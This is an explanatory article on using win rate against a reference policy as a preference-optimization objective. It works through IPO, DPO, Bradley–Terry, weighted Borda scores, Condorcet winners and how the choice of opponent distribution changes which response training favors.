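# Win rate against a reference policy as an objective for preference optimization

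## Preference data, policies and the win rate

Preference optimization is one of the later stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Most methods first estimate a numerical reward for every response. Others aim at a simpler quantity, the win rate, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the model's response to one from a fixed opponent. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, identity preference optimization (IPO), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Whether maximizing the win rate is sensible depends on where the comparisons come from, who makes them, and what the opponent is.

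### Comparisons and the people who make them

In the setting formalized by Azar and colleagues, a fixed distribution μ (typically a language model) independently generates two responses, y and y', to each prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The dataset holds the prompt, the winner and the loser. In some projects, annotators rank a longer list of responses, and the ranking is then split into pairs.

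The preference probability p(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y' for the given prompt, with a tie counting one half. This probability is not observed directly. Each recorded choice is a single random draw that favors y with probability p(y ≻ y'), and most pairs in a real dataset have very few recorded choices.

Suppose that p(y ≻ y') is 0.6. Everyone might slightly prefer y, and choose it only six times in ten because the difference is small and they are sometimes inattentive. Or 60% of people might firmly prefer y while 40% just as firmly prefer y'. With one label per pair from anonymous annotators, both populations produce the same data, and the only way to distinguish them is to ask the same person the same question again. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats alignment as a voting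 problem, observe that standard methods assume the first case by default, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That is reasonable where evaluators mostly agree. Where they differ in values, averaging the labels determines how much each person's preference counts rather than estimating a fact about the responses. How to weigh people's preferences against each other is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

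### Three responses, three groups of annotators

An invented case makes the second kind of population concrete. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and every annotator holds a fixed ranking:

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

Each preference probability is the sum of the shares of the groups that hold that preference. Only the largest group ranks A above either B or C, so p(A ≻ B) = p(A ≻ C) = 0.6. The 60% and 30% groups both rank B above C, so p(B ≻ C) = 0.9. Each entry below is the probability that an annotator prefers the row's response to the column's, with a response against itself counted as a tie.

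| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. This makes A a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each alternative in head-to-head comparison. However, 40% of the annotators rank A last, while none rank B last. The table doesn't show these rankings directly, but B's win rate of 0.9 against C partly reflects them.

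### Reward models, the KL penalty and DPO

The usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. The first fits a reward model, a function r that assigns a single number to each response. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of one unit of reward thus corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. For a recorded pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the logistic loss is

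−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. If real preferences do follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow.

The three-response example shows how restrictive the Bradley–Terry assumption is. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so A should beat C at 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. No three rewards reproduce the table, so minimizing the logistic loss can only fit it approximately.

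The second step trains the policy, π, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It maximizes

average of r(y) over the policy's responses − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting away from a model already known to write sensible text, and τ sets its strength. For any fixed reward the best policy has a closed form:

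π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

With τ = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to a rival by about 2.7. With τ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a small error in the reward can cause a very large change in behaviour. In practice, developers approximate this optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which takes a lot of compute and is sometimes unstable.

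Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a route without a separate reward model. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in a few lines. Solving the closed form for the reward yields

r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z,

where Z is a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses nothing but differences in reward, so Z cancels. Putting the expression into the logistic loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

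−log σ( τ log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − τ log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

Ordinary gradient descent on the recorded pairs can minimize the DPO loss. When Bradley–Terry fits the preferences perfectly, DPO and the two-step pipeline have the same optimal policy. DPO drops the reward model but still assumes that a single number per response explains the choices. Azar and colleagues set out to remove that assumption.

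### The win rate of a response and of a policy

Their alternative works with the preference probabilities themselves. The win rate of a response is its average preference probability over opponents drawn from μ:

W(y) = average of p(y ≻ y') over y' drawn from μ.

A policy's win rate is the average of W(y) over the policy's own responses and, with many prompts, over the prompts too. Suppose the opponent answers B half the time and C half the time. Then W(A) = 0.6, and W(C) is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and C has a win rate of 0.45. Any policy scores 0.5 against itself, because p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) add to one.

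Using the win rate as a training objective means replacing the learned reward in RLHF with W(y). The policy then maximizes its win rate against μ minus τ times its KL divergence from π_ref. Unlike the learned reward, W(y) always lies between 0 and 1, and it exists for any table of preference probabilities, including the one above that Bradley–Terry cannot represent. IPO optimizes this objective with a loss computed from recorded pairs, much as DPO does for the objective with a learned reward. Halpern and colleagues call W(y) a Borda score, after a voting rule.

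### Win rate as an evaluation score

Many people will know the win rate from leaderboards, where evaluators use the same formula to score models after training. They choose an opponent that many models can be compared against and apply no KL penalty. A training objective, by contrast, determines the direction of every update. A developer can train a model with DPO, whose loss is not a win rate, and still report its win rate.

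AlpacaEval is the standard example from 2023 and 2024. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the score is the average of these probabilities. A language model therefore stands in for the population of annotators, and its preferences affect the score. When Dubois and colleagues ran the baseline model against its own standard answers, an instruction to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and an instruction to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) reached 70.16% with a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. A statistical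 correction for length narrowed the range in Dubois and colleagues' test to 41.9–51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

That correction deals with one known bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared raw verdicts from a GPT-4.1-mini judge with human labels for six models and found that the judge could rank the models in the wrong order. Sampling error also makes small gaps hard to interpret. *What Is Missing* (2026), which is typical of recent research practice, scored its trained models against Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts. The best variant won 52.0% of comparisons and a random one won 49.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.6 points on each figure.

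A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between models once most of them beat it nearly every time. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, keeps win rate as its primary metric but compares models with human experts' work, with the option of using stronger models as the baseline later. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a domain expert compares the two deliverables without knowing which is which, and the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties. The second figure counts a tie as a full success, so it is not the win rate defined above. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had since moved to an internal follow-up, GDPval v2.

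Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed baseline. Visitors vote blind between two anonymous models, and the site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November with 1526 points, four ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. On the conventional chess scale, a four-point lead means winning about 50.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, in 27th place with 1482 points, would win about 44% of its contests with the leader. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the annualized revenue of Arena's paid evaluation service at $100 million and described every major laboratory as a user. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Singh and colleagues' finding that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only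 the best, and that the platform sampled closed models more often than open ones.

The Arena votes also show that a high win rate against a particular opponent does not establish that people found either answer acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. Voters could declare both answers bad, and the share of such votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. Across the whole platform, a model drawn from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

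### Two meanings of "reference"

The training objective contains two fixed distributions, and authors use the word "reference" for both. The opponent, μ, supplies the responses to beat, so it affects the win rate. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model to stay near, and it affects only the penalty. The two are often the same. If a laboratory samples its pairs from the model it is about to train, then μ = π_ref, and training starts with a win rate of exactly one half and a penalty of zero. If it instead reuses comparisons from last year's model, or takes a public dataset with responses from a dozen systems, then μ is the old model or the mixture, π_ref is the new starting point, and the initial win rate could take almost any value.

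Azar and colleagues distinguish the behavior policy μ from the reference policy π_ref in their mathematics, but not consistently in their wording. They introduce μ as the "behavior policy", then say in the next sentence that the responses come from "the reference policy". Hu, Kong and colleagues treat the two as one policy. They draw the training pairs from π_ref and describe the reward behind IPO as the win rate against π_ref. Halpern and colleagues begin with separate symbols but later describe the trained policy as following a Borda score weighted by the base policy, which is correct only if the comparison candidates came from that policy. Hu, Song and colleagues, who write about evaluation, use "reference model" to mean AlpacaEval's baseline, an opponent that no policy has to stay near.

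In the three-response example, C's win rate depends on the opponent. It is 0.1 against an opponent that always answers B and 0.5 against one that always answers C. Replacing π_ref changes neither win rate, only how much the objective penalizes the policy for favouring C.

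## Expected win rate as a weighted Borda score

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted a voting method in 18th-century France. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one, and a third place none. The candidate with the most points wins.

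Suppose 100 annotators vote on the three responses in the shares given earlier. A gets two points from each of the 60 annotators who rank it first and nothing from the other 40, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of those 60, two from each of the 30 who rank it first, and one from each of the remaining 10, for a total of 130. C gets 50. B wins, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

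### From points to win rates

A candidate gets one point for each pairwise win, so we can relate its score to W(y). Let n be the number of voters and m the number of responses.

1. A voter gives y one point for each rival y' that the voter ranks below y.
2. Add up the points by rival instead of by voter. The total for y is then the number of voters who prefer y to y', summed over all rivals y'.
3. The number of voters who prefer y to y' is n · p(y ≻ y'), so points(y) = n · Σ p(y ≻ y'), with the sum running over the m − 1 rivals.
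4. Dividing by voters and by rivals gives points(y) / (n(m − 1)) = Σ p(y ≻ y') / (m − 1).

The right-hand side is y's average share of pairwise wins. For B, dividing 130 points by 100 voters and two rivals gives 0.65, the average of its shares against each rival, 0.4 and 0.9. Every rival has the same weight, 1/(m − 1). Replacing these equal weights with the probabilities μ(y') gives W(y) = Σ μ(y') p(y ≻ y'). A policy's expected win rate is therefore the average weighted Borda score of its responses.

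The last line uses only pairwise tallies, so developers can compute the score without asking anyone for a full ranking. An annotator's choices don't have to be consistent with any ranking. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein derive the Borda rule for voters whose pairwise choices may be cyclic, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Ties cause no trouble. Counting one as half a win amounts to splitting the points for two adjacent places equally. Self-comparison needs more care. An opponent drawn from μ will sometimes give the same response as the one it is up against, and W(y) counts that as a tie too, the convention that Halpern and colleagues also adopt. If μ gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, then

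W(A) = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567

W(B) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.600

W(C) = (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.333.

Training on win rate against this opponent targets B. Leaving out the self-comparisons gives A, B and C scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25, so the ranking does not change. This always holds with equal weights, because including the self-comparison moves every score toward one half by the same proportion. With unequal weights, the choice can change the ranking. Against an opponent that answers B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, A leads B by 0.58 to 0.56 when self-comparisons are included, but B leads A by 0.65 to 0.60 when they are left out.

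### An objective before language models

Researchers were already optimizing this score in the dueling-bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks two options, called arms, and sees which one a user prefers. The arms might be two versions of a search engine's ranking algorithm. As with preference data, the feedback is a noisy choice between two things, and the pairwise probabilities do not by themselves determine which arm is best. Most early work looked for the Condorcet winner.

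Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues (2013), in *Generic Exploration and K-Armed Voting Bandits*, generalized the problem to a crowd with mixed preferences. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, credit them and another group from 2013 with pointing out a shortcut. The learner pairs an arm with a randomly chosen rival and records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average result is the arm's Borda score, so the learner can treat the duel as an ordinary numerical reward. Similarly, for the weighted score, one comparison against an opponent drawn from μ gives an unbiased but very noisy measurement of W(y).

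Jamieson and colleagues define the Borda score as the probability of beating an arm drawn uniformly from the others. The number of comparisons sufficient to find the winner grows roughly with the sum of 1/gap², where each gap is the difference between the winner's score and another arm's. In the three-response example, A's gap of 0.05 contributes 400 to that sum and C's gap of 0.40 contributes about 6, so nearly all the comparisons go toward separating B from A.

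Later work kept using the Borda score where a Condorcet winner may not exist or may change over time. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) uses the highest cumulative Borda score as its benchmark when preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) applies the score where wins can be circular, as among basketball teams.

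*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) averages an arm's win probabilities over an arbitrary reference distribution, which is the formula for W(y), and presents this as a new framework. Uniform weights recover the ordinary Borda score, while putting all the weight on the Condorcet winner ranks that arm first. For example, against an opponent that always answers A, W(A) is 0.5 while W(B) and W(C) are both 0.4. The weighted score can therefore express either criterion. However, putting all the weight on the Condorcet winner requires knowing which arm it is, and Suk and Agarwal's algorithm has to estimate the right weights as it runs.

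*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the uniformly weighted Borda score, with self-comparisons included, to describe how Bradley–Terry reward learning handles disagreement.

### Why B beats A

With equal weights, the Borda winner is the candidate with the best average rank. B averages 1.7, A 1.8 and C 2.5. If the model answers B instead of A, the 60 annotators in the largest group each get their second choice instead of their first, a loss of one place. The 30 in the next group each get their first choice instead of their last, a gain of two places, and the remaining 10 each gain one place. More annotators lose than gain, but the total gain is 70 places against a loss of 60 because those who gain move further on average.

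Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support or pairwise dominance. The direct contest between A and B is only one term in each response's average. B loses that contest by 20 points but has the higher average because it beats C by a much wider margin than A does. Whether B is the right answer depends on whether counting places is a fair way to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

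### The axiomatic case for Borda

Social choice theorists often defend a voting rule by listing properties that a fair rule should have and proving that no other rule has them all. Peyton Young did this for Borda's rule in 1974, using four properties:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's favorite wins.
- Cancellation: if the voters split evenly over every pair of candidates, all the candidates tie.
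- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters both put the same candidate on top, so does the combined group.

Consistency matters when preference datasets are pooled. If a laboratory finds that one response is best among both its American and its Indian annotators, it would expect that response to remain best in the combined data. With a fixed μ it does, because the pooled win rate is the average of the two groups' win rates, weighted by size. Many other voting rules are not consistent. Young later proved that the only consistent rules that treat all voters equally and all candidates equally are scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner, so a developer who insists on the Condorcet winner has to give up consistency in Young's sense.

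*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives a newer defense that bears more directly on A and B. It starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of ranking three or more candidates satisfies four conditions at once. Three are mild. The fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective ranking of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two against each other.

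Borda's rule violates this condition. Suppose the 30% who rank B over C over A change their minds about C alone and now rank B over A over C. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed, yet A now beats B by 150 points to 130. Maskin uses a pair of elections with the same structure to argue that Arrow's condition is too strict. A voter who places C between B and A probably sees a larger gap between them than a voter who places C below both.

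The proof starts with three utility values, high, middle and low, and assumes that every assignment of them to the three candidates is equally likely beforehand. If C lies between the other two, the utility gap between those two is high minus low. If C lies below them, the gap is high minus middle, which is smaller. Averaging over all possible triples preserves the inequality.

Maskin therefore weakens the condition. The collective ranking of two candidates must stay the same only if each voter ranks the two the same way and also places the same number of others between them. He then proves that Borda's rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies this modified condition and five others:

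- It produces a ranking for every possible set of ballots.
- It treats voters equally.
- It treats candidates equally.
- It responds positively when a candidate rises on someone's ballot.
- It meets a weaker form of Young's consistency, which applies only when the separate groups produce identical complete rankings.

His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite electorates, with the added requirement that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the result too much.

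These results assume equal weights, which are rare when training against a real opponent. Weighting by μ keeps Young's consistency and the equal treatment of voters, but it gives up neutrality, since the responses' scores depend on how often the opponent produces each of them. With four or more responses, it can also violate Maskin's modified condition. A voter who ranks x above y adds (μ(x) + μ(y))/2 to x's lead, plus the total probability that μ assigns to the responses in between, so this amount depends on which responses lie between x and y, not just how many. The axioms support Borda's rule but give no reason to prefer one set of unequal weights over another.

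### The case for the Condorcet winner

The case for A is that most people choose it over B. A also meets a stronger condition than being a Condorcet winner, because 60% of annotators rank it first.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) make this case for language models in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. In their example, two people out of five rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority ranks blue first. If green is removed, blue beats red three votes to two. They consider it a defect that an option with no first-place votes can change the outcome, and propose maximal lotteries instead. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats by majority margin on average. When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery selects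 it.

Maskin would read the same ballots differently. He claims that his modified condition prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom to the top of some ballots. Green is not a spoiler by this definition, because nobody ranks it first. It changes the result because two people rank it between red and blue, which suggests that they strongly prefer red to blue. So the two papers disagree about whether green's position is noise or information, which depends on how well ranks track strength of preference.

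Jamieson and colleagues defend Borda with an example built to favor it. One arm, the Condorcet winner, beats every other arm 51% of the time. A second arm beats the first only 49% of the time but beats all the rest every time. With ten arms, their Borda scores are 0.51 and 0.94. It would be odd to prefer the first arm, and a slight error in estimating its margins could keep it from being identified as the Condorcet winner.

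This is a good argument against letting tiny majorities decide everything. It is a weaker argument for choosing B in the three-response example, where A wins by 60 to 40 and would keep its lead under any reasonable sampling error. Choosing B requires the further assumption that the 40% who rank A last mind getting A more than the 60% mind getting their second choice. The rankings make that somewhat more likely under Maskin's assumptions, but they don't establish it for any particular group of people.

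### Does Borda favor bland answers?

Halpern and colleagues report a classic complaint that the Borda rule can favor bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. An example with four responses shows how strong this effect can be.

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | X | M | N | Y |
| 49% | Y | M | N | X |

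X is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of a majority. But M, which is nobody's first choice, has the highest win rate against a uniform opponent, at 0.625, compared with 0.508 for X, 0.493 for Y and 0.375 for N. Training on win rate would therefore push the model toward M.

That may be the right outcome if everyone has to get the same answer, since M gives each annotator their second choice, while X gives 49% of them their last. But M could also be an evasive reply that both sides just dislike less than the opposing view. The table would look the same, because rankings don't record how good each reply is.

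M's win also depends on N. Every annotator prefers M to N, which raises M's average. Without N, X leads M by 0.507 to 0.500. A compromise response therefore benefits when the opponent often produces something that everyone agrees is worse, so how strong the blandness objection is depends partly on μ.

### When majorities go in circles

Sometimes no response beats all the others. Jamieson and colleagues found no such response, called a Condorcet winner, in a Microsoft web-search dataset used in their experiments. In the standard small example, three groups of equal size rank x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y, respectively. Two thirds of people prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

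W(y) is still defined for every response because it is an average of probabilities. The scores are numbers, so they can always be ordered, even when the majority preferences behind them form a cycle. In this symmetric cycle, each response scores 0.5. Maskin shows that any ranking rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a tie here.

A score of 0.5 does not distinguish this cycle from a population in which everyone is indifferent among all three responses. If the same three groups instead make up 40%, 35% and 25% of annotators, the majorities still form a cycle, but against a uniform opponent y scores 0.533, x 0.517 and z 0.450. These scores look like an ordinary ranking with y on top, and a reader cannot tell from them that 65% of annotators prefer x to y, or that 60% prefer z to x. More information is lost as the number of responses grows, since ten responses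 have 45 separate pairwise probabilities but only ten scores.

An exact tie should leave the model at π_ref, since no response would raise the win rate and the KL penalty discourages any change. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that training is noisy, so one of the tied responses would probably get a slightly higher estimated reward and the model would drift toward it. With τ = 0.01, overestimating one response's win rate by 0.02 multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 7.4.

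## How the opponent distribution decides which response wins

In the three-response example, training on win rate targets B if the opponent gives each response equally often, and A if the opponent always answers A. Subtracting one win rate from the other shows where the target switches:

W(A) − W(B) = 0.1μ(A) + 0.1μ(B) − 0.3μ(C).

A's win probability is 0.1 higher than B's when the opponent responds with A or B, and 0.3 lower when the opponent responds with C. The two responses therefore have equal win rates when exactly a quarter of the opponent's responses are C. The target is A when C's share is below a quarter and B when it is above.

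| Opponent's mix of A, B and C | W(A) | W(B) | W(C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

C never has the highest win rate, even though it determines which response does. It loses to both A and B by majority, so its win rate can't exceed 0.5. The average win rate weighted by μ is always 0.5, because it is the win rate of μ against itself. Some other response must therefore have a higher win rate than C. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner never has the lowest win rate.

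For any two responses x and y, the difference is

W(x) − W(y) = [p(x ≻ y) − ½] · [μ(x) + μ(y)] + Σ μ(z) [p(x ≻ z) − p(y ≻ z)],

where the sum runs over all the other responses z. The direct contest between x and y counts only in proportion to how often the opponent gives one of those two answers. A language model can word a long reply in a vast number of ways, and each exact wording usually has a tiny probability. For two particular replies, then, almost the whole difference comes from how they do against third parties.

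All of this can happen even when majority preferences are consistent, as they are here, where a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every fixed μ, some table of preferences has a Condorcet winner that IPO does not rank first. With three or more responses, there are also consistent majority orders for which changing only μ can move the best response to any position except last.

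They also prove, more encouragingly, that every Condorcet winner comes first against some μ. The distributions in their proof give more weight to the responses people prefer, as a competent model might. But the right μ depends on the preferences, which a developer doesn't know before collecting comparisons. The opponent distribution also varies by prompt, since a model may rarely give bad answers to one question but often give them to another. A single training run could therefore push the model toward the majority's favorite on some prompts and toward the compromise on others.

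### When every opponent gives the same winner

The ranking does not depend on μ if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires p(x ≻ z) to be at least as large as the larger of p(x ≻ y) and p(y ≻ z) whenever both are at least one half. In the example, p(A ≻ C) would have to be at least 0.9, but it is 0.6. Raising it to 0.8 would move the threshold from a quarter to a half, and at 0.9, B could no longer overtake A.

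To see why the condition is enough, suppose that it holds and that p(x ≻ y) ≥ ½. Then x does at least as well as y against every possible opponent response z:

- If p(y ≻ z) ≥ ½, the condition applies to x, y and z in that order, and p(x ≻ z) ≥ p(y ≻ z).
- If p(z ≻ x) ≥ ½, the condition applies to z, x and y in that order, so p(z ≻ y) ≥ p(z ≻ x). Subtracting both sides from one gives p(x ≻ z) ≥ p(y ≻ z).
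- In the remaining case, x beats z and z beats y, so p(x ≻ z) > ½ > p(y ≻ z).

Averaging over z with any weights preserves the inequality, so W(x) ≥ W(y) for every μ. The condition also rules out majority cycles, so a finite set of responses has at least one that never loses a majority contest. That response has the highest win rate against every opponent. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the whole ranking that IPO produces.

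Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy the condition. If r(x) ≥ r(y) ≥ r(z), the reward gap between x and z is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and the logistic function preserves that order. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove the Bradley–Terry case directly in Proposition 4.1 of *Preference learning made easy*. Without a KL penalty, the policies with the highest win rate are exactly those that give only highest-reward responses, regardless of the opponent. This remains true if the objective averages any strictly increasing function of the preference probability instead of the probability itself.

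Even then, μ affects how far apart the scores are. Suppose p(A ≻ C) were 0.931, the value that Bradley–Terry requires given the other two probabilities. A would lead B by 0.1 against an opponent that never answers C, but by only 0.031 against one that always answers C. With τ = 0.05, the closed form given earlier, with W(y) as the reward, multiplies A's probability relative to B's by 7.4 in the first case and by 1.9 in the second. In this example, a stronger opponent therefore makes the policy favor A over B more strongly. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this result for a class of Bradley–Terry preferences with a few competing good responses and a long tail of poor ones.

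Real preferences may not be regular enough for the invariance to hold. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the assumption of one score per model on Chatbot Arena votes and finds departures related to how similar two models' answers are. Allowing for cyclic preferences barely improved predictions of new votes in the same data. The departures instead change the scale of a comparison, making some contests more or less lopsided than the scores imply. A change of scale doesn't reverse any majority, but it can break strong stochastic transitivity. The three-response example likewise has a consistent order but irregular margins. The Arena result is about whole models averaged over many prompts, though, so it doesn't establish how often the best response to a single prompt depends on μ.

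### Where the opponents come from

The developer chooses which models write the responses. Zhang and Ranganath note that in open-source preference datasets, the two responses in a pair often come from the same model or mixture. IPO's loss also requires them to be independent draws. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) lists the base model, a fine-tuned model and a previous model as possible sources of the first response, and takes the second from a separate opponent policy. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) first analyze an opponent equal to π_ref, then extend the analysis to others, such as the GPT-4 baseline in AlpacaEval-style pipelines.

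If several models supply the opponent's responses, the win rate is the average of the win rates against each model, weighted by its share of those responses. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes such a weighted mixture of outside models, arguing that varied opponents give broader feedback. The weights also affect the target. Suppose a current model answers C 10% of the time and an older one does so 50% of the time. If the older model supplies more than 37.5% of the opponent's responses, C's overall share exceeds 25% and the target changes from A to B. The proportions of a data mixture therefore affect whose preferences count, though the people choosing them probably don't think of the choice that way.

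Filtering has a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of variants of an answer in a candidate set can reflect sampling and filtering as much as human preference. Suppose the opponent answers A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%, so that B leads by 0.59 to 0.57. A developer then removes half of the C responses for low quality. C's share falls to about 18%, and A now leads by 0.56 to 0.54. The developer has removed only responses that nobody ranks first, and no annotator has changed their mind. (Adding near-copies of a response shifts μ in the same way.)

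If the developer removes C completely, the objective reduces to a majority vote between A and B, and it no longer reflects that 40% of annotators prefer even C to A. Removing poor responses seems like ordinary data cleaning, and it spares annotators from judging easy comparisons, but the filtered dataset doesn't necessarily give a better answer.

Some methods choose μ deliberately. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a sampling distribution for DPO that makes better use of limited human feedback, and recommends collecting more comparisons from the policy as it improves. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, in which case the best response doesn't depend on μ and a developer can choose μ purely for efficiency. If the model is wrong, a more efficient sampling scheme may also change which response wins.

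Chen and colleagues describe it as common practice to mix in comparisons from the current model and to update the reference policy periodically. This can reverse the direction of training partway through. Suppose μ and π_ref both start uniform over A, B and C, with τ = 0.1. B, the compromise, has the highest win rate, and the optimal policy after one round answers A 40% of the time, B 56% and C 4%. This round moves the model toward B mainly by teaching it to avoid C. The developer then uses the resulting policy as both the new opponent and the new reference. Because C has almost disappeared, A, the majority's choice, now has a higher win rate than B, and after a second round the policy answers A 62% of the time and B 37%.

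Refreshing the opponent leads to A here because A is a Condorcet winner. Chen and colleagues prove that when majority preferences form a cycle, the process can oscillate indefinitely if updates are aggressive and most new comparisons come from the current policy. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

### Experiments that change the opponent

The most direct measurements come from model evaluation. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, using each model in turn as the fixed baseline. They then compared each ranking with the one they got by comparing every model with every other. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the baseline to 0.818 with o3. Of the 231 pairs of models,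 about 5 were ordered differently from the full-comparison ranking with the best baseline and about 21 with the worst. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking varied more, from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as the baseline to 0.324 with o3.

o3 was also the strongest of the 22 models, and baselines near the top or bottom of the ranking generally did worst. The main reason is that lopsided contests carry little information. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts reveal nothing about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting a five-point edge between two models takes 617 prompts on which their results against the baseline differ. With o3 as the baseline, that requires about 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice the size of the benchmark.

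More prompts would reduce this lack of information, but the switch from A to B at one quarter would remain even with unlimited data. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, the share of informative comparisons accounts for about 59% of the variation in how well the baselines did. The rest could partly reflect real differences in what each baseline rewards, but the results don't demonstrate this. Their experiment ranks finished models using automated judges, so it shows that the choice of opponent matters but doesn't measure its effect on a trained policy.

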